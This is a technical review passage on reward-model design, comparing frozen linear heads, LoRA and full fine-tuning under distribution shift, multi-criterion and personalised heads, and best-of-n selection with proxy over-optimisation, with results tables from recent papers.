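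In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied distribution shift in weak-to-strong learning, where a small model labels data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small teacher on half of a preference dataset and had it estimate the probability that each response in the other half was better. They then trained a larger student on those estimates with LoRA and tested it on other datasets about the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness.

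Their remedy, called ANCHOR, penalises the average squared distance between the student's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty covers only the response's tokens. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama student that learned from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset about helpfulness:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
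|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. In other runs, the advantage over the teacher disappeared. One Qwen student, trained with an extra loss that rewards confident predictions, was 1.2 points better than its teacher on the safety dataset it had learned from but 0.4 points worse on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

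ANCHOR had the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. It failed in some cases, such as a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 that scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%. Weak labels caused little of the accuracy loss on unfamiliar datasets. A large model trained on one dataset's original labels was on average 5.2 points less accurate on a second dataset than a model trained directly on the second dataset. Weak labels widened this gap by only 0.2 points with ANCHOR, compared with 1.2 under ordinary fine-tuning.

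The remaining 5.2 points reflect differences between the datasets, which differ in much more than subject matter. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, while the other two helpfulness datasets use human judgements. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy because the new labels reflect different preferences, and protecting its features would not prevent that loss.

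**How much to preserve.** Making ANCHOR's penalty 100 times stronger, which keeps the student closer to the original features, reduced the Llama student's advantage over its teacher from 3.6 to 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and from 8.2 to 5.3 on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that the student needs to move its features a moderate distance. Halving the rank of the LoRA matrices from 16 to 8 gave an advantage of only 2.9 points on Anthropic Helpful. Limiting change can help, but the best way to limit it varies with the test data. Penalizing changes to the weights, rather than the hidden states, gave an advantage of 4.2 points on Anthropic Helpful but beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, 9.0 to 7.9.

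### What linear probes recover after fine-tuning

Le and colleagues then froze the Llama students, which had already been trained on preferences, and fitted new linear probes to their features using the original HelpSteer3 labels. Probes on the ANCHOR student were 4 to 5 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful than probes on the ordinary student, and about 1 point more accurate on UltraFeedback. A linear head could therefore recover less preference information after ordinary fine-tuning than after ANCHOR.

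The experiment did not include a probe on the original Llama model, so it cannot show whether ordinary fine-tuning destroyed information or ANCHOR added it. The probes may also have missed information in the features. On HelpSteer3, the probe on the ordinary student scored 71.1%, below the 75.7% that the student's own head reached after learning from the teacher's noisier labels.

ANCHOR's higher accuracy carried over to choosing responses. The student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without it. Le and colleagues did not train policies against either version.

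### Comparing head-only, LoRA and full training

In other recent experiments, training fewer weights does not consistently improve accuracy under shift. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to generate varied training examples, trained reward models with either a frozen backbone or LoRA. LoRA gave larger improvements across RewardBench's categories, and the paper attributes the difference to the limited capacity of head-only training.

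Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which concerns detecting unsafe prompts rather than predicting preferences. The study put classification heads on a decoder, which reads text from left to right, and on an encoder, which reads it in both directions. The scores on two unfamiliar datasets were:

| Model and test set | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
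| Decoder, WildJailbreak | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Decoder, ToxicChat | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Encoder, WildJailbreak | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| Encoder, ToxicChat | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The decoder's differences are similar in size to the variation between training runs, but none of the four supports the idea that changing fewer weights protects accuracy under distribution shift. The output format had a much larger effect. Decoders trained to write a verdict with a reason scored about 69 on WildJailbreak with either method.

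*Tiny Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, found that DoRA, a variant of LoRA, clearly beat full-rank fine-tuning on reasoning in reward models with 150 and 400 million parameters. It also froze the lower layers to preserve general language features. This is a sensible compromise between training only the head and fine-tuning the whole model, but the paper did not measure its effect separately.

The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty. Yang and colleagues, *GRAM* and *Less is Enough* all used the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (2025) consists mostly of prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used, and the original's leading models score at least 20 points lower on it. Some of that drop comes from harder questions, since its designers expanded the most challenging subjects. But small differences on the original benchmark, such as the frozen Llama's 0.8-point lead, are weak evidence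 about accuracy on new prompts.

### When each design wins

Sorting the comparisons by fine-tuning's lead on familiar data reveals a pattern. Positive numbers mean that the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the frozen head.

| Comparison | Lead on familiar data | Lead on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, average | +2.2 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 400,000 pairs | +2.7 | −0.8 and −1.5 |
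| Gemma-2B, 8,000 pairs | +3.9 | −3.7 and +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs | +4.9 | +1.7 and +0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 400,000 pairs | +5.3 | +2.3 and +8.6 |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs | +8.3 | +7.0 and +1.7 |

On shifted data, frozen features matched or beat fine-tuned ones when they trailed by less than about 4 points on familiar data. A small gap suggests that the original features already contain most of what fine-tuning would add. Developers can measure this gap without shifted data, but it is only a rough guide, drawn from six comparisons. On the satellite images, fine-tuning led by 7.4 points on familiar data but still trailed by 4.6 on shifted data.

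A frozen head is therefore most promising with a strong backbone, a few thousand labels and test data very unlike the training data. The experiments on stored embeddings suggested that noisy labels also favor a frozen head. For Gemma-2B on HHH-Alignment, interpolating between the results for 8,000 and 40,000 pairs gives a break-even point of roughly 24,000 pairs, but noise in that test makes the figure very uncertain.

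Ordinary fine-tuning, with LoRA or in full, is the better choice when labels are plentiful and new text will resemble the training data, or when the frozen head is much less accurate on familiar pairs. The evidence does not consistently favour LoRA or full fine-tuning when new text differs from the training data.

Fine-tuning with a penalty for losing the original features has the best record overall. GRM beat both the frozen head and ordinary fine-tuning at every data size on Gemma-2B, and ANCHOR usually beat its competitors. But GRM's loss function failed on the three-billion-parameter Llama, so developers need to test it on their own backbone.

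Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning did best on both familiar and shifted images, and it takes little extra compute. Yang and colleagues, *GRAM*, and Le and colleagues left it out of their comparisons, so we don't yet know how well it works for preferences. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* trains the backbone first and then fits the final heads, so the heads cannot undo any distortion from training the backbone.

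None of these designs can learn a standard of judgement that is missing from the training labels. Razin and colleagues' linear head was trained on chat, and its accuracy fell almost to chance on mathematics. The large Llama trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% after training on the right dataset. In such cases, a few labels from the new domain may help more than any choice about freezing. Wang, Gan and colleagues' reward model, trained first on general response pairs and then on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, reached 75.6% on summaries, while a model trained on all 92,000 comparisons reached 77.8%.

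## Separate heads for separate criteria and people

A reward head gives each response one score, which has to combine every quality people care about and the tastes of everyone who supplied labels. Suppose half the labellers always prefer detailed answers (d = +1) and the other half always prefer brief ones (d = −1). The differences between chosen and rejected responses are then +2 and −2 equally often. For a head with weight w on detail, the Bradley–Terry loss is

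½ log(1 + e^(−2w)) + ½ log(1 + e^(2w)).

The loss is lowest at w = 0, so the head learns to give detail no weight. Any other weight ranks all of one group's pairs correctly and all of the other's wrongly. Two heads on the same feature, with weights of 1 and −1, would rank every pair correctly for both groups.

Fine-tuning the backbone would not help the single head. A backbone can combine the prompt with the response when the right length depends on the prompt, but here nothing in the text shows which group the reader belongs to. If 70% of labellers prefer detail, the head learns to reward it, just as it learned to reward length when 70% of prompts asked for long answers. Its accuracy is then 70% overall, but 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority.

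### ArmoRM

ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has 19 linear heads on a frozen, preference-trained backbone with eight billion parameters. Each head predicts one rating, such as helpfulness, safety or the readability of code. A small network called a gate decides how much each rating counts. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 non-negative weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The final score is

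R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) [rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ r_verbose(x, y)].

The subtraction is there because most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues choose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset.

The gate can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and almost none for a math problem, without relying on the backbone to combine the prompt with the response.

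ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. The largest gains were on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Part of the overall gain may come from the data used to train the gate, about a million preference pairs that included mathematics and code. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not compare the gate with a single new head trained on the same data.

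The gate also does not resolve disagreement between people. Its only input is the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights.

### Multi-Head ProbeRM

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* uses the plain average of five heads as its final score, without a gate. Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models as ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, using LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze the backbones and fitted separate heads for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context.

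The criteria came from 70 human-labelled comparisons. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote a rubric for each comparison, and a smaller model checked that the rubric led to the labelled choice. GPT-6.1-Sol condensed the surviving rubrics into 25 criteria, five for each head. It and DeepSeek-4.1-flash then scored both responses in 9,400 pairs from 1 to 5 on each of the five qualities. Each head predicts the average of the two models' scores as

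s = 1 + 4σ(w·z + b),

where z is the standardised hidden-state vector and b is a constant. Because the heads learn from ratings of single responses, their scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee.

The table shows accuracy on four test sets, with two other reward models for comparison:

| Test set | ProbeRM 4B | ProbeRM 8B | Skywork 8B | ArmoRM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
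| RewardBench 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 65.4% |
| JudgeBench | 61.5% | 65.3% | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| RM-Bench | 73.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| xf-edu-preference | 61.5% | 64.4% | 56.5% | 53.6% |
| Average | 66.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

The last test set is the most relevant to human preference. It has 1,000 pairs of answers from educational applications, and professional teachers chose the better answer in each pair. The other three mostly test whether a model can recognise correct, safe or compliant answers.

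Scoring all four test sets took 1,351 seconds with the smaller model and 1,997 with the larger one. AutoRubric, a judge that writes out its assessment, took 17.5 and 20.6 times as long with backbones of the same sizes. OpenRubric, another such judge, took more than four times as long on the teachers' pairs. Ordinary scalar reward models with seven or eight billion parameters took 1,626 to 1,806 seconds, so the speed comes from scoring in one pass rather than separate heads.

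Wang, Wu and colleagues also fitted the five heads to Qwen3 without the first-stage LoRA training. Average accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 64.7% for the smaller model and from 68.1% to 66.0% for the larger one. These heads still beat the LoRA-trained scalar models, which averaged 61.3% and 62.5%. Most of the final accuracy therefore comes from Qwen3's original features, not the LoRA training. But Qwen3 is a chat model, so its developer's preference training may have shaped those features.

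The heads' advantage over the scalar models probably comes from the detailed AI scores. Heads that read only the last layer averaged 65.2% and 67.9%, so the extra layers explain little of the advantage. Fitting heads to the original preference labels with the same features would test this directly, but the paper does not do so.

A single head fitted to the average of the five AI scores did almost as well as five separate heads, averaging 65.9% against 67.0%. The results are close because the average of five linear functions is also linear. With ordinary least squares, fitting one head to the average score gives exactly the average of the five heads' weights, so the two designs differ only because of the σ in each head and the details of training. Separate linear heads can improve rankings substantially if the weights used to combine them vary with the prompt or the person. With a fixed average,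 their main benefit is to show why a response scored well or badly.

**Whether each head measures its own criterion.** To test this, Wang, Wu and colleagues took 200 good responses and had DeepSeek-4.1-flash damage each one in five different ways, with people checking and correcting the edits. The table shows how far each head's average score fell:

| Damage to | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
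|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For each kind of damage, the matching head's score fell the most, and it fell in at least 87.5% of the 200 cases. The paper's introduction also states that each head's score drops most sharply under its own kind of damage, but the table shows this only for clarity. The accuracy score fell four times as far when the writing became unclear as when the facts became wrong. The clarity edits may have been more drastic. Even so, a low accuracy score by itself does not show that a response contains factual errors, and a policy trained on these scores might raise its accuracy score more by writing clearly than by getting facts right.

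### Learning from AI models' scores

A head fitted to AI models' scores learns to predict those scores. It predicts people's scores only to the extent that the models agree with people, and collecting more AI scores cannot remove the error caused by their disagreement.

For average preferences, the gap between AI and human judgments may be small. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But AI judges make systematic errors. *PromptOps* (2026) lists a bias towards wordy or fluent text and a preference for text from the judge's own model family, both of which a head could learn. Consistent scores don't rule out errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters.

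Averaging the scores of two AI models helps little when their errors are highly correlated. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This halves the variance when the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% when the correlation is 0.8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

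The results on the teachers' pairs show that ProbeRM's heads capture some human preference, but not whether training on human ratings would have worked better. ArmoRM could be used to test this, because one of its heads learned helpfulness from human annotators' ratings and another from GPT-4's. Comparing the two heads on new human choices would show how much the source of the ratings matters when the features are the same.

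### Combining several frozen reward models

Reward models trained on different data may detect different qualities, so another approach is to combine several of them. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze three eight-billion-parameter reward models: Skywork-Reward-V2, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. They trained a small network, which takes the models' hidden states and scores as input, on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots.

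The network maps each model's hidden state to two vectors. An added loss pushes the "shared" vectors of different models to agree, and another keeps each model's "private" vectors distinct from the others'. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on held-out Chatbot Arena pairs and on human preferences from PPE, which the training data did not include:

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PPE |
|---|---|---|
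| Skywork, original score | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned with LoRA | 66.3% | 59.8% |
| Skywork, new head on frozen features | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| Average of the three models' scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Fused hidden states | 68.0% | 61.7% |

Fitting a new head to one frozen model raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 6.4 points, and fusing all three models added another 1.2. Averaging the models' scores did worse than using Skywork alone, because the average gives weaker models the same weight as the best one. Adding as many as four more models to the fusion lowered accuracy on both test sets.

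The new head also slightly outperformed LoRA on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This fits the earlier pattern that a head on frozen features does well when those features already contain most of what fine-tuning would add. However, the backbone was already a strong reward model, and the LoRA result comes from a single training run.

### Finding preference directions without naming them

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, create many heads without ratings for separate criteria. They compute the chosen-minus-rejected vector v for each of 550,000 comparisons, subtract the mean vector from each, and calculate the covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix, called principal components, are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The researchers use each of the first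 100 components as the weight vector of a head.

To fit a new user, the method measures each head's Bradley–Terry loss Lᵢ on a few of that user's comparisons and gives the head a weight proportional to e^(−Lᵢ). A perfect head has a loss near 0 and gets only about twice the weight of a head that scores both responses equally, which has a loss of 0.69. A head that scores the rejected responses much higher than the chosen ones can have a very large loss and get almost no weight. The method therefore works largely by removing heads whose scores contradict the user's choices.

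Luo and colleagues argue that the principal components approximate the direction that preference training would find, but their argument is flawed. It replaces 1 − σ(x) with ½ + cx and requires c to be positive, but the correct value is −¼, for which the only solution is a head whose weights are all zero. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns v into −v but leaves v vᵀ unchanged, so apart from the centring step, the directions show how paired responses differ, not which ones people preferred. The new user's labels have to supply that information.

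The experiments are more convincing. The "users" were the categories of RewardBench and five criteria from another test, RPR, such as humour and scientific rigour. Each head combination learned from 15 comparisons per category on RewardBench and five per criterion on RPR:

| Frozen backbone | Test | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
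| Llama-3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

On the Gemma-2B reward model, random heads also beat the trained head by a wide margin, so much of the gain there came from having a few labels for the criterion in question, which the trained head did not get. Principal components still beat random heads in every row of the table, including on the Gemma model not trained as a scorer. For that model, the paper's text reports gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but these figures match the comparison with random heads. The table shows gains of 7.1 and 5.0 points over the trained head.

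The results were unstable with only three labels, and on RewardBench they stopped improving at about 15 labels. Learning a real person's preferences may take more, because a person's choices usually mix several criteria and are less consistent than labels for a single criterion.

### Heads for individual people

A separate head for every person would need thousands of weights per person and far more labels than most people provide. *LoRe* (2025) reduces the number by having everyone share a few heads and learning only how to mix them for each person. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, use the same design on the frozen features of Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference-trained model. On human data they use two shared heads, v₁ and v₂, and the score for person u is proportional to

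π_u (v₁·h) + (1 − π_u) (v₂·h),

where π_u is between 0 and 1. A single number therefore describes each person. If the shared heads preferred detailed and brief answers, people in the two groups from the opening example would be near opposite ends of this range.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human choices. One has comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 paid annotators, whom *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also treats as individual users. The other has conversations from 38 active Chatbot Arena users. Xu and colleagues trained the shared heads on half of the people in each set, with 100 labels per person for the summaries and 25 for the conversations. For the other half, the "new" people, they kept the shared heads fixed and fitted only the mixture, with 50 labels per person for the summaries and 12 for the conversations. MRM, the method from *One Adapts to Any*, instead learns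 a starting point that adapts quickly to each person.

| Method | Summaries, training group | Summaries, new people | Chat, training group | Chat, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head for everyone | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL, labelled pairs only | 69.5% | 69.7% | not reported | not reported |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

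PerSPL improved accuracy over a single shared head by 5.8 to 7.5 points on summaries and by about 3 points on chat. The chat data came from Chatbot Arena, which often pairs chatbots of very different quality, and this may leave less room for personal taste. The chat results also varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs, and the 38 very active users in the chat data may not resemble other users.

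PerSPL also learns from responses that nobody has labelled. For each person, it provisionally labels these responses based on whether their scores for that person are high or low. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, so an extra loss pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. On summaries, the unlabelled responses raised accuracy in the training group from 69.5% to 70.7%. Without the extra loss, they lowered it to 63.7%.

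Training settings may matter more than the unlabelled data. When trained only on labelled pairs, PerSPL has the same kind of head as LoRe and learns from the same comparisons, yet it scored 4.2 points higher in the training group.

Most people provide few labels. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) found a median of seven comparisons per user in Chatbot Arena after filtering, and 22 in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. Shared preferences can partly make up for this shortage. In *PEBS* (2026), a single reward model fine-tuned on pooled PRISM choices was 64% accurate for people outside its training data.

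Personalisation may also add little once a model has learned from a diverse group. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM preferences with and without a learned vector for each person, then invited 530 of the original participants back to compare the models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points above the original model, and personalisation added only another 1.5. Changes in preferences over the two-year gap are unlikely to explain the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that their earlier written preferences still applied. The study tested fine-tuned policies rather than reward heads, so it shows how much people valued personalised responses, not how accurately a head could predict their choices.

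Kirk and colleagues also tested whether AI models could supply the missing personal labels. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models in the experiment as that person would. Across all participants, the model strengths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those estimated from the human rankings. But GPT-4o identified an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for predictions from the person's own ratings. AI-generated labels are therefore a much better substitute for a group's average preference than for one person's.

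## Choosing the best of several responses

Pairwise accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the response that best-of-n selects, because it averages over all pairs, including pairs of mediocre responses, while best-of-n's choice depends only on the responses that score highest.

### A rare shortcut

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a head's score equals the quality unless the response contains a shortcut, such as a confident phrase that the head overrates. One response in 100 contains a shortcut. These responses have a quality of −2, but the shortcut adds 10 to their score, so they score 8 and beat almost every ordinary response.

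This head's pairwise accuracy is about 98%, because only about 2% of random pairs set a shortcut against an ordinary response. Compare it with a noisy head, whose score is the quality plus an independent normal error with the same spread as the quality. The noisy head's pairwise accuracy is only 75%. The table shows the expected quality of the response that each head picks:

| n | Chance that the pool contains a shortcut | Head with a shortcut (98% accurate) | Noisy head (75% accurate) |
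|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.6 | 2.0 |

If the pool contains no shortcut response, the 98% head picks the best response, which is better on average in a larger pool. But the chance that a pool of n responses contains no shortcut is 0.99ⁿ, which falls as n grows, so expected quality peaks at about n = 13 and then declines. A benchmark of 1,000 random pairs would include only about 20 with one shortcut response, so a head that got all of those wrong could still score about 98%.

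Even without a shortcut, picking the best response is harder than ranking a pair. *RMGAP* counts an item as correct only when the reward model scores the preferred response above every alternative. If errors were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 80% would give a success rate of 51% against three alternatives and 3.5% against 15. Actual success rates should be higher because real errors are correlated: a good response that is scored too low loses many comparisons at once.

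A head that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one, whatever the gaps between its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this and shows that reinforcement learning has no such guarantee.

### When more samples make the pick worse

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in 2022, using proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and fully trained backbones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. They found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

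best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage from over-optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak reward is 1.25, at n of about 1,400. Doubling β halves the peak reward and moves the peak to n of about 12. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

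Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Those proxies were fully fine-tuned GPT-3 models, but heads on newer frozen backbones have learned something from 1,000 comparisons or fewer.

Random error alone cannot explain the decline. In the example, half the variance in the noisy head's score comes from quality, so a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that differ from the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

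Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare how hard the two methods optimise. Their gold rewards were more similar when compared at the same proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which errors cause a decline. They rank the possible responses by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality at rank u. The expected quality of the pick is

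V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

The factor n u^(n−1) is the probability density of the highest rank among n random draws. At n = 64, 47% of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. In the shortcut example, Q(u) rises until u = 0.99 and is −2 above that. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q(u) does. If Q(u) never falls as u rises, more samples never lower V(n). If Q(u) has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first n where another sample does not raise V(n).

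They also consider a score that equals the quality, which has an upper limit, plus an error:

| Distribution of the error | Quality of the pick as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the upper limit |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | Levels off below the upper limit |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Eventually returns to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but with a wider spread for bad responses | Can end up below that of a random pick |

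A response can get an extreme score because it is good or because the scoring error is large. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that the response is much more likely to be good. With Laplace errors, an extreme score is only limited evidence of quality. If half the responses are correct (quality 1), half are wrong (quality 0) and the error has a scale of 1, accuracy levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%, as the number of responses grows. With heavy-tailed errors, good and bad responses are almost equally likely to get an extreme score.

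Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving the Python programming test MBPP+, the responses with scores in the top eighth were worse than average. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, best-of-n was worse from the start than picking a single response at random.

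In those six cases, choosing a cap on n from half the data raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 responses. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.9 points. Pairwise ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the new measure did (areas under the curve of 0.972 and 0.983, where 1 is perfect). Low pairwise accuracy is therefore a useful warning, although it does not show where to set the cap. Pessimistic selection, which lowers the scores of responses for which the head's predictions are uncertain, is another way to limit the loss of accuracy.

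### A frozen head trained on edited captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tests a linear head on a frozen backbone for choosing the best of several responses. The backbones are instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They take images as well as text, so the results may not carry over to text alone. The head has 2,048 weights on the smallest model, and its input is the hidden states of one layer, averaged over the response.

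The training pairs need no human preference labels. The chosen response is a human-written image caption, and the rejected response is an altered copy of it. Most edits change a colour, a number or a position, such as turning a red fence blue. Others reorder the sentences, attach the end of another image's caption or substitute a different caption.

The best layer to read was 4 below the top in the two-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the four-billion model and 12 below in the two largest. In the four-billion model, reading the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%, on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. But the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the layer. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used for this, the gain was 2.1 points. In the smallest model, changing the loss, the number of steps or the amount of data altered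 accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

**The rejected examples.** Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the Bradley–Terry loss and setting the gradient to zero gives

w* = (1/λ) × the average of σ(−w*·v) v,

where v is a pair's difference vector. The best head is therefore a weighted average of these vectors. Changing how the rejected responses are made changes the difference vectors, and so usually the head, even when the features stay the same.

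The researchers tested this with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They trained one head on edits that clearly lowered CLIP's score and another on edits that barely changed it, with 15,000 pairs each. The heads nearly tied on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories, at 60.3% and 59.7%, but they had learned quite different rewards. On VL-RewardBench's questions about hallucination (describing things that are not in the image), the head trained on score-lowering edits led by 6.4 points, 78.4% to 72.0%. On reasoning, it trailed by 6.6 points. The cause is less certain, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens and missed the edit in 43% of the full set of pairs. The heads may differ partly because one learned from edits near the start of captions and the other from edits near the end.

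On Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias questions, the head on the two-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head on the eight-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The smaller model's heads tended to give shorter responses higher scores (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), while the larger model's heads tended to give longer ones higher scores (0.44). The safety and bias result left the larger model with a lower overall score, 65.9% against 70.8%, even though it was more accurate in the other five categories, 65.8% against 60.2%.

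Most edits do not change a caption's length, but the training loss also compares each caption with altered captions of other images. With batches of eight, these comparisons make up seven-eighths of the total, and they do not force the head's weight on length to be zero.

The researchers also trained on RLAIF-V, a curated collection of preference pairs labelled by AI models. The table shows accuracy with the smallest backbone and 15,000 pairs. The VL-RewardBench column leaves out questions that overlap with RLAIF-V.

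| Training pairs | Backbone | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one edit | Frozen | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 72.7% |

Unfreezing the backbone raised the score on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points. On held-out RLAIF-V pairs, the frozen head scored 8.6 points lower than the fine-tuned model (55.1% to 63.7%). This fits the earlier pattern, in which a frozen head that does much worse than fine-tuning on familiar data also does worse on unfamiliar data. The backbone's features probably separate a caption from its edited copy more clearly than they separate two complete answers. The captions were also longer, so the head trained on them saw more than twice as many tokens.

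### Picking from 16 candidates

The same researchers then used their heads to choose among 16 responses from Qwen3-VL models. These are the accuracies on 500 hard questions about images:

| Selection method | 2B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Most common answer | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Highest probability under the untrained 2B model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Head on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
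| Head on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect choice | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The heads helped most with the larger generator, which often repeated the same wrong answer, but they did not significantly beat the untrained model's probabilities. The better head differed between generators, so no single benchmark ranking could have predicted both results. On two standard tests, MathVista and MMMU, choosing the most common answer beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

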